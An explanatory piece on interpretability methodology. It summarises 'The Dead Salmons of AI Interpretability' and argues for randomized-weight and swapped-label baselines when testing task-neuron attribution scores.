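*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, interpretability methods have the same problem, because feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a measure of uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. It also raises the problem of identifiability, which is whether an interpretability question has a unique answer.

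An untrained network would probably pass part of the usual test for task neurons. If researchers select the neurons whose removal should raise the loss, removing them will tend to raise it more than removing random neurons does, even if the network has learned nothing. This mainly confirms that the score is a reasonable estimate. A fall in accuracy is more informative, because an untrained network has no ability to lose. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a control, but GPT-2 is a trained model, though a weak one. Running their selection on one of the large models with its weights randomized would show how much of the grouping by domain comes from the prompts and the architecture alone.

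A trained model with the wrong labels would be another useful baseline. Suppose that a model chooses between "positive" and "negative", that the loss depends only on the margin between them, and that the correct label has a probability of p. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has a size of 1 − p if the label in the data is correct. If someone swaps the labels, it has a size of p and the opposite sign. Swapping the label therefore multiplies the absolute score of every neuron on that example by the same number:

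p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.8, every score becomes four times as large, but the neurons' ranking does not change. On a single example, Leng and Xiong's score would select the same neurons for classifying the review correctly as for classifying it wrongly.

Over a whole dataset, the two lists can differ, because swapping the labels gives more weight to examples on which the model is confidently right. The difference is easy to measure. If the lists are nearly the same, the selection depends on which neurons affect the choice between the two words, and hardly at all on whether they help the model choose correctly. Signed scores avoid this problem, because a neuron that helps with the original labels hinders when they are swapped.
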